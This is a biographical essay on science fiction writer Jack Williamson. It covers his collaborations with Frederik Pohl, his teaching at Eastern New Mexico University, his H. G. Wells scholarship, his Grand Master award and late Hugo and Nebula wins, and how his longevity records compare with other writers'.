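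Frederik Pohl was the literary agent for both men when they met. Williamson sent him *The Conquest of the Abyss*, a novel about colonising the ocean. It had stalled even though he had carefully worked out its undersea cities, transport and government. Pohl wrote most of *Undersea Quest* (1954) from this material, took Williamson's suggestions and produced the final version. For the sequels, *Undersea Fleet* (1956) and *Undersea City* (1958), he and Williamson agreed on the plot by letter, Williamson wrote a rough draft, and Pohl rewrote it.

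The Undersea books were for teenagers, and reviewers judged them as such. Villiers Gerson, quoted in Gnome Press' *45. Undersea Quest*, called the first a "simple, pleasant juvenile". Floyd C. Gale, in a review reprinted in Gnome Press' *70. Undersea City*, described the last as "a gee-whiz yarn" that reached its young audience.

Williamson drew the idea for the Starchild books from *The Great Frontier*, in which the historian Walter Prescott Webb argued that democracy, capitalism and Protestantism were products of the frontier. Webb feared for them now that the frontier had run out. Williamson therefore invented the Reefs of Space, an endless new frontier where people could escape an oppressive central government. He wrote a story called "The Iron Collar Man" and worked out the conflict, and Pohl rewrote what he supplied. *The Reefs of Space* appeared in book form in 1964 and *Starchild*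 in 1965.

Williamson and Pohl disagreed over the third book, *Rogue Star* (1969). Williamson wrote a first draft entirely from the point of view of the monster, which he wanted to make sympathetic. Pohl felt the draft didn't entirely work and insisted on giving large parts of the story to a human character. Williamson thought the published novel was pretty good but always regretted not finding out what his own version would have become.

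Critics have disagreed about the partnership, even within SF Encyclopedia. Its entry on Williamson describes the Undersea series as routine and says the Starchild books fail to combine space opera with metaphysics. But its *Pohl, Frederik* entry praises the collaborations as "vigorous and competent", and credits Williamson with clear action and Pohl with an economical style.

These arrangements reversed the roles of his apprenticeship to Miles Breuer. Williamson was now the veteran who supplied the ideas, and a younger man turned them into a finished book. This was a practical way to use drafts that might otherwise have gone unpublished, but the person who finished the book strongly influenced what kind of book it became, as happened with *Rogue Star*.

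### Student and teacher

The strip *Beyond Mars* didn't fill Williamson's week, so he began taking courses in mathematics and electronics at Eastern New Mexico University (ENMU) in Portales to improve his science. When the strip ended, he asked for a graduate assistantship in English, found that he enjoyed teaching, and never went back to electronics as a career. He thought it was wonderful to be paid for reading good literature and talking about it.

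He received his BA, summa cum laude, and his MA in 1957. His unpublished master's thesis, "A Study of the Sense of Prophecy in Modern Science Fiction", was on a subject that had interested him since his prize essay of 1928. He taught English at the New Mexico Military Institute in Roswell from 1957 to 1959 and at the University of Colorado in 1960. ENMU appointed him associate professor that year. He completed his Colorado doctorate in 1964, the year he turned fifty-six, and became a full professor in 1969.

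Williamson taught twelve hours a week. His courses included linguistics, film, advanced composition, English as a second language and James Joyce. He told Truesdale that the variety kept him from getting bored, but that he wrote mostly in the vacations. Teaching took up much of his writing time and removed the financial pressure to write.

Williamson did write some novels on his own. In *Bright New Universe* (1967), a white-supremacist group tries to stop humans from contacting aliens, fearing that contact would encourage minorities to revolt. He was particularly pleased with *The Moon Children* (1972) and disappointed that it didn't sell better. The Encyclopedia's critic finds both that book and *The Power of Blackness* (1976) "surprisingly insecure".

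### *H. G. Wells: Critic of Progress*

In his doctoral dissertation on Wells's early science fiction, Williamson argued that the early Wells had seriously doubted progress. Wells spent much of his later life campaigning for a world state, and many people remembered him as a simple optimist.

Williamson gave the main reasons when he discussed Wells with McCaffery. Wells had learned about evolution through the biologist Thomas Huxley's interpretation of Darwin, which gave him a realistic way to imagine the future. But evolution also left humans with aggressive instincts that had been useful up to a point, and technology made them far more dangerous. Williamson thought Wells had dramatised this best in *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, in which a scientist surgically remakes animals as people and they revert to beasts. One chapter of the study, listed in Author Wars' *The Limits of Progress*, is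 titled "The Limits of Progress: Human".

The universe is another limit. At the end of *The Time Machine*, the traveller reaches a far future in which humanity has died out. McCaffery asked Williamson whether he accepted that vision, and Williamson replied that human life was pretty much irrelevant in the cosmos, which neither knew nor cared what happened to people. He said that species either adapted or disappeared.

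Other critics had found pessimism in the early Wells before Williamson did. The critic Hughes explains that Anthony West had claimed Wells was pessimistic by nature and had adopted his progressive views against his own intelligence and artistic sense. Bernard Bergonzi then developed the idea through a full analysis of the early fiction. By 1961, three years before Williamson finished his doctorate, critics had largely rejected the charge that the early Wells had a naive faith in progress. But Williamson brought a working science fiction writer's experience to the question and, as a convinced Freudian, traced how Wells's psychological development showed in his stories.

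Williamson's *H.G. Wells* (1967) first ran in the magazine *Riverside Quarterly*, in five parts over two years. Mirage Press published the book in February 1973, with a first printing of 1,500 copies, according to Author Wars' *H. G. Wells*. The Encyclopedia's critic complains of "some methodological clumsiness" but finds the book valuable on Wells's complicated attitude to progress and the world state.

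### Getting science fiction into the catalogue

The first college science fiction course Williamson knew of was the one Mark Hillegas taught at Colgate University in 1962. He read about it in *The National Observer* and showed the article to his colleagues at ENMU, who let him start his own in 1964.

He later used the same argument on a much larger scale. In the late 1960s he gathered what he had heard about courses and library collections for a talk at a convention in California. Then, at a 1970 meeting of the new Science Fiction Research Association, he passed round a questionnaire asking teachers to describe their courses. Over four or five years he collected some 500 descriptions from colleges in the United States and Canada. He distributed about 1,700 copies of a list of them to help teachers convince department chairmen and curriculum committees that the subject was legitimate.

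It is hard to tell how many courses Williamson's list helped to start, since nobody seems to have counted the committees that changed their minds. The 500 courses it described already existed, and he found so many because the subject was spreading without him. But the list would have refuted the easiest objection, that no serious college taught science fiction, and it gave new teachers hundreds of examples to borrow from.

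Williamson privately published a guide, *Teaching Science Fiction*, in 1973 and edited an essay collection, *Teaching Science Fiction: Education for Tomorrow*, in 1980. McCaffery says the 1980 book quickly became a standard guide. The Research Association gave Williamson its Pilgrim Award for scholarship in 1973. McCaffery considers this academic work his most significant contribution to the field in the 1960s and 1970s.

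Williamson had mixed feelings about the new scholars. Three years after the award, he told Truesdale that science fiction teaching needed standards, but that some academics were "near-sighted, opportunistic" and driven by the need to publish. He thought much of their scholarship was neither scholarly nor necessary. He also worried that novelists would start writing for critics instead of the public. He mentioned Samuel R. Delany, whose long experimental novel *Dhalgren* he had sampled and found deliberately formless.

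### Technology and the New Wave

In 1976 Williamson told Truesdale that people had lost too much faith in "everything and everyone", including technology. They could no longer live without it, he said, and were more likely to save themselves by using it sanely than by deciding that it had ruined them. He was then writing a newspaper column in which he tried to forecast the next hundred years. He liked to end each column hopefully, but sometimes found it difficult.

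He made the same case at greater length in his conversations with McCaffery, held in the mid-1980s and published in 1991. McCaffery brought up Ursula K. Le Guin's idea of a rural, anarchist society as an alternative to technological progress. Williamson greatly admired her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness*, but he thought any utopia without technology was wrong-headed. He argued that although fire had burned forests and ploughs had devastated the land, such advances had also let more people live more comfortably, and that nobody would willingly give up antibiotics or electricity.

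He added that forest fires had hurt more people than accidents in nuclear laboratories. That comparison proves little, since people have lived with fire for thousands of years and very few have worked in a nuclear laboratory. It also leaves out nuclear weapons, which worried Williamson far more. Later in the same interview he said that aggressive people now had the means to end evolution.

Williamson told McCaffery that opening up the atom had been the most important scientific advance since the 1920s, judging by its effects so far, but that the computer might have a bigger impact in the long run. Computers were already one of his reasons for hope in 1976, when he told Truesdale that, with technology in education and computing, people could do pretty much anything they wanted.

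His view of the New Wave, the 1960s movement for literary experiment in science fiction, became harsher over the same years. In 1976 he said that mainstream novelists had tried most of its innovations long before, but that its attention to style had improved the whole field. He did not object to difficult books as such, and loved Joyce's *Ulysses*. He still granted to McCaffery that the movement had sharpened writers' awareness of language, but he now said that it came from a "wrong headed terror of technology and an ignorance of science" and had failed to move people. If *Dhalgren* belongs to the New Wave, it counts against that last claim, since he himself had told Truesdale that it had sold about a quarter of a million copies.

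Williamson's defence of technology does not contradict "With Folded Hands", his story about a machine that nobody can switch off. He argued that people could not do without technology, but never that it was safe.

His attack on the New Wave is harder to reconcile with his own fiction. He complained that its writers forecast "mechanized oppression" and "universal frustration", which is a fair description of life under the humanoids. He could answer that he understood the science better or that his pessimism was less glib, but he could not consistently object to a story just because it made a technological future look terrible.

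He was also pessimistic about individual freedom, more because of society than because of machines. He told McCaffery that the West had endangered the freedom of the individual by exaggerating it. Countries such as China taught children early to put the state first, and he suspected that the future would be like that. He expected the most aggressive and least merciful to win the struggle between large groups. He thought individual freedom might disappear within a century or so, and said he would regret losing it because he valued it himself. McCaffery observed that Williamson's heroes were often romantic individualists and his villains the people who wanted order. Williamson agreed; he sympathised with the rebels but doubted that a society of rebels could survive.

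### Leaving the faculty

Williamson left his full-time post in 1977. According to some accounts, Eastern New Mexico University let him go during a financial crisis. The university's own history, *Jack Williamson Lectureship*, says that he retired, as Williamson did when he spoke to Tibbetts in 1983. He was sixty-nine, an ordinary age to retire. A budget crisis could still have hastened his departure, and both he and the university might have preferred the politer word. The evidence for retirement is stronger, though, because it comes from Williamson and the university, who knew what had happened.

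## Grand Master, memoir and late novels, 1976–2006

Williamson was still teaching full-time in 1976 when the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) gave him its Grand Master award for lifetime achievement. He went on to publish a memoir and more than a dozen solo novels, and won his first Hugo at seventy-seven and his second at ninety-three.

### The Grand Master award

SFWA's officers choose the Grand Master, while its members vote on the Nebulas, its awards for the year's best fiction, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *SFWA Grand Master Award*. The recipient must be living. An early rule allowed no more than six Grand Masters in a decade, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *SFWA Grand Master Award* lists six for the first ten years: Robert Heinlein, Williamson, Clifford Simak, L. Sprague de Camp, Fritz Leiber and Andre Norton. Since 1995 SFWA has given the award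 almost every year.

SFWA's president seems to have had the most say in choosing the Grand Master. *the grandmaster* (Sanford, 2008) quotes the writer Tom Purdom, who said that the president makes the choice "with the concurrence of the current officers and the past presidents". The editor Gardner Dozois agreed and said he knew of several cases in which the president had got his way, sometimes against stiff opposition. Purdom was describing the practice in 2008, but he knew how the officers worked in the 1970s because he had been SFWA's vice president in 1971–72 and a regional director from 1976 to 1978.

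SFWA lists Frederik Pohl as president from 1974 to 1976. If Purdom was right, Pohl picked Williamson. The choice is easy to defend, because Williamson had been publishing science fiction for more than forty-seven years, eleven years longer than Heinlein, and the other officers had to agree. It still looks a little like favouritism, since Pohl was Williamson's former agent and the co-author of seven of his books.

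Reference works date Williamson's Grand Master award to either 1975 or 1976, and both are right. SFWA explains that it conferred the award in 1975 and held the ceremony in 1976. Heinlein's award also has two dates, 1974 for the decision and 1975 for the banquet.

Williamson was president of SFWA from 1978 to 1980, after receiving the Grand Master award. De Camp became a Grand Master in 1979, presumably chosen by Williamson.

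### *Wonder's Child*

Bluejay published Williamson's autobiography, *Wonder's Child: My Life in Science Fiction*, in 1984, the year he turned seventy-six. He described it as a book about his own life and "most of all about the times of wonder" he had treasured. Each chapter opens with short notes on the scientific discoveries and world events of the years it covers, then returns to New Mexico.

Williamson had kept careful records of what he wrote, where he sent it and whether it sold. Gregg Thurlbeck, who reviewed the later edition in Rambles' *Jack Williamson, Wonder's Child*, describes how the book includes these sales and rejections alongside farm chores, trips abroad and therapy for depression. The memoir is therefore unusually frank about failure for a writer's memoir. Thurlbeck found that Williamson was seldom confident of his skill but never doubted that he was meant to write science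 fiction, and thought this combination had helped him change with the field.

The payments were never large. The Los Angeles Times reports that Williamson earned $750 from *The Legion of Space*, his first hardcover book, when Fantasy Press reprinted the serial in 1947. That was thirty times what he had received for "The Metal Man", and it helped persuade him to go back to writing full-time.

Thurlbeck complained mainly about gaps in the memoir. Living far from the publishing business gave Williamson some detachment, but readers hoping for a history of the field will find too little about E. E. "Doc" Smith, Heinlein or Isaac Asimov. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction values the memoir more as evidence of what the early pulps meant to their first young readers, especially those who grew up on farms and in small towns. SF Gateway's *New Book of the Week* (2014) recommends it warmly, but SF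 Gateway was selling the e-book.

The memoir won a Hugo in 1985. The award is named after Hugo Gernsback, who had bought Williamson's first story. Readers who are members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugos, while professional writers vote on the Nebulas.

The 1985 convention met in Melbourne. The Hugo Awards' *1985 Hugo Awards* lists the four books that *Wonder's Child* beat for best related nonfiction:

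- *The Faces of Science Fiction* by Patti Perret
- *Sleepless Nights in the Procrustean Bed* by Harlan Ellison
- *In the Heart or in the Head* by George Turner
- *The Dune Encyclopedia* by Willis E. McNelly

Turner was Australian, so local loyalty can't have helped Williamson much. Readers of the trade magazine *Locus* ranked *Wonder's Child* only fifth in their nonfiction poll.

BenBella published a new edition in September 2005, adding chapters on the twenty years since the first and about 25 pages of Williamson's diary from the Second World War. Thurlbeck was glad to have a more complete book, but he found the new chapters drier and less revealing than the old ones and thought the diary mostly repeated what Williamson had already said.

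### Decline and recovery

After *The Moon Children* and *The Power of Blackness* appeared, John Clute, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry on Williamson, thought for some time that Williamson's old age would be a slow decline. *The Best of Jack Williamson* (1978), a collection of old stories, reminded readers of his early strengths, but Clute calls the next new book, *Brother to Demons, Brother to Gods* (1979), weak. *The Humanoid Touch* and *The Queen of the Legion*, sequels to his famous series, did not dispel the impression of decline.

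Clute dates the recovery to *Manseed* (1982), which Williamson published the year he turned seventy-four. Clute found the novel fresh. It uses space opera to explore genetic engineering, the subject of *Dragon's Island* thirty years earlier.

*Lifeburst* (1984), published the year Williamson turned seventy-six, is a novel of interstellar power politics in which others carve up the Earth. Clute calls it "grim and engrossing" and sophisticated about sex. Its sequel, *Mazeway* (1990), is closer to a book for teenagers, with young heroes who must pass a galactic test to prove that humanity deserves better things. In *Firechild* (1986), published when he was seventy-eight, new discoveries in biology offer a route beyond ordinary human life. Clute notes that this was very much the fashion of the 1980s, and Williamson was evidently still adapting to his markets, as he always had.

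Clute sees "astonishing youthfulness" in Williamson's work of this decade. Other readers were less enthusiastic, and none of the three novels received a Hugo or Nebula nomination. The Science Fiction Awards Database, which also tracks recommended-reading lists, shows *Lifeburst* in two reference guides and has no entries for *Manseed* or *Firechild*. Clute may still be right about them, but the claim that Williamson's work recovered rests largely on his judgement.

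The novels of the 1990s were again mixed. *Beachhead* (1992) sends an expedition to a Mars that matches what scientists then knew about the planet, but Clute thought the plot belonged to a much earlier era. *Demon Moon* (1994) falls between science fiction and fantasy. In *The Black Sun* (1997), a starship's crew find the remains of an older civilisation.

Williamson did better with short fiction. Readers of the magazine *Science Fiction Age* voted "Terraforming Terra" their favourite novelette of 1998 and "Engines of Creation" their favourite novella of 1999, when he was ninety or ninety-one.

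### "The Ultimate Earth" and *Terraforming Earth*

"The Ultimate Earth" appeared in *Analog* in December 2000, when Williamson was ninety-two. The magazine, formerly called *Astounding*, had serialised his *The Legion of Space* sixty-six years before. The story won the Hugo for best novella in 2001 and the Nebula in 2002.

Apart from retrospective Hugos for old stories, these were the first nominations his fiction had received for either award. Yet *Analog* readers ranked "The Ultimate Earth" only fourth among the magazine's novellas that year, and it came eighth in the *Locus* poll. Some Hugo and Nebula voters were probably honouring Williamson as well as the story. But both the convention members who vote for the Hugo and the professional writers who vote for the Nebula chose it, which would be surprising if the story had little merit.

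*Terraforming Earth* followed in 2001, the year he turned ninety-three. It returns to the idea he had introduced in "Collision Orbit" in 1942, but this time the planet to be made habitable is Earth. In 2002 it shared the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, a juried prize for the best science fiction novel of the year. Williamson had then won prizes named after both of the editors who had shaped his early career. A jury is less likely than a popular vote to reward an author for being well loved, though its members would have known who he was.

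His last novel, *The Stonehenge Gate*, is about a gateway under the Sahara that leads to other worlds. *Analog* serialised it from January to April 2005, and Tor published the book the same year, when he turned ninety-seven. His final completed story, "The Mists of Time", came out in an anthology in February 2006.

In *Interzone* in 1999, Williamson said he had never written bestsellers or made much money, but had spent most of his life doing something he enjoyed. He wished he could live another century. In 2004, at ninety-five, he attributed his persistence to hard work and constant inquiry. He subscribed to numerous science journals, magazines and newspapers, and told the *Albuquerque Journal* that he had "a vast curiosity about our universe, our origins and its probable future".

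Curiosity explains why Williamson kept writing, but he also needed people to keep buying his work. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Longevity in Writers* argues that careers this long are partly due to science fiction's close community of editors, publishers and fans, who look after their elders. Williamson benefited from this support more than most writers in the field.

### The records

Hachette Australia calls Williamson "by far the oldest recipient" of the Hugo, at ninety-three, and of the Nebula, at ninety-four. He may still have been ninety-three when he received the Nebula, because the banquet takes place in spring and he turned ninety-four on 29 April 2002.

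Williamson was by far the oldest of about a thousand finalists for the Hugo's four main fiction awards between 1973 and 2025, according to Jed's *Hugo finalist ages* (2025). The average age was about forty-five, and the next oldest finalists were in their late seventies. Jed left out works with more than one author, and his ages can be off by a year, but neither flaw matters much with a gap of some fifteen years.

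Williamson's nearest rival in age among the Nebula winners in Nicholas Whyte's *Hugo and Nebula winners over 65* is Carol Emshwiller, who was born in 1921 and won for a story of 2005. Whyte's list stops at the awards for 2010, but no later winner has come close. Williamson's age records for the Hugo and the Nebula both still stood after the 2026 awards, apart from one posthumous credit. The Hugo Awards' *2026 Hugo Awards Results* (2026) credit Ursula K. Le Guin, who died in 2018 and would have been ninety-six, as writer of the winning graphic novel, an adaptation of *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Williamson is therefore the oldest person to have won a Hugo for fiction while alive.

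Admirers, including Edelman (2008) in *Celebrating Jack Williamson's centennial*, also say that he published in nine consecutive decades. This is true if they mean calendar decades, since "The Metal Man" appeared in December 1928 and he published new stories in every decade from then to the 2000s. EBSCO's biography calls him the only science fiction author to have done this. The same entry incorrectly gives the year of his death as 2002 instead of 2006.

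The claim that Williamson was the only science fiction writer whose career fell in nine decades is hard to defend. Counting by calendar decades favours anyone who starts near the end of one. James Gunn, his collaborator on *Star Bridge*, published his first story in September 1949 and remained active until he died in late 2020, so his career of about seventy-one years also falls in nine decades. Ray Bradbury reaches nine if a 1939 story in a fan magazine counts, and Pohl does if a 1937 poem counts.

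Career length is a fairer measure, and Williamson still holds the record for the field, according to the Encyclopedia's entry on longevity, updated in December 2025. His first and last stories are just over seventy-seven years apart. Pohl's career spans seventy-six years if the poem is counted. Robert Silverberg published his first professional story in February 1954 and is still active. If he continues, he will pass Williamson in the spring of 2031, at the age of ninety-six.

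### Back in Portales

After Williamson retired from ENMU, the university made him professor emeritus and persuaded him to return to co-teach two evening classes, one in creative writing and one in fantasy and science fiction. According to the Los Angeles Times, he taught every spring until about 2002. BenBella, the publisher of the 2005 memoir, says he was still teaching in 2005, but author biographies on publishers' websites can easily be out of date.

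Williamson began giving books and papers to Eastern New Mexico University (ENMU) in 1967, ten years before he retired. The university's *About Jack Williamson* dates its science fiction library from those first donations. His gifts came to include original manuscripts and rare books, and the library set up a special collections area to hold them. ENMU describes its science fiction collection as one of the world's leading ones. The university renamed its liberal arts building after him in 1995, and in 2000 it created a chair in his name that periodically brings a visiting professor to Portales for a semester.

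The Science Fiction Awards Database lists other honours for Williamson besides the Grand Master and Pilgrim awards. He entered the First Fandom Hall of Fame in 1968 and received the Skylark Award in 1985 and the Forry Award in 1986. In 1994 he received both the World Fantasy Award for life achievement and the Big Heart Award. He entered the Science Fiction Hall of Fame in 1996 and received lifetime awards from the Horror Writers Association and the Writers of the Future contest in 1998. He was named World Horror Grandmaster in 2004 and received the Robert A. Heinlein Award in 2006.

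Williamson died at home in Portales on 10 November 2006, aged ninety-eight. Bradbury told the Los Angeles Times that at nineteen he had met Williamson and shown him some "awful stories", and that Williamson had been too kind to say how terrible they were. Clute wrote that, for many people, Williamson's death marked the symbolic end of twentieth-century science fiction.

He had appeared that spring at the Jack Williamson Lectureship, which Eastern New Mexico University founded when he retired in 1977. Its first guests were his old collaborators Gunn and Pohl. Writers, editors and fans still come to Portales for it every spring, and all events except the lunch are free. The university scheduled the 2026 lectureship for 9–11 April, with Ursula Vernon, who writes as T. Kingfisher, as guest of honour and Connie Willis as mistress of ceremonies.
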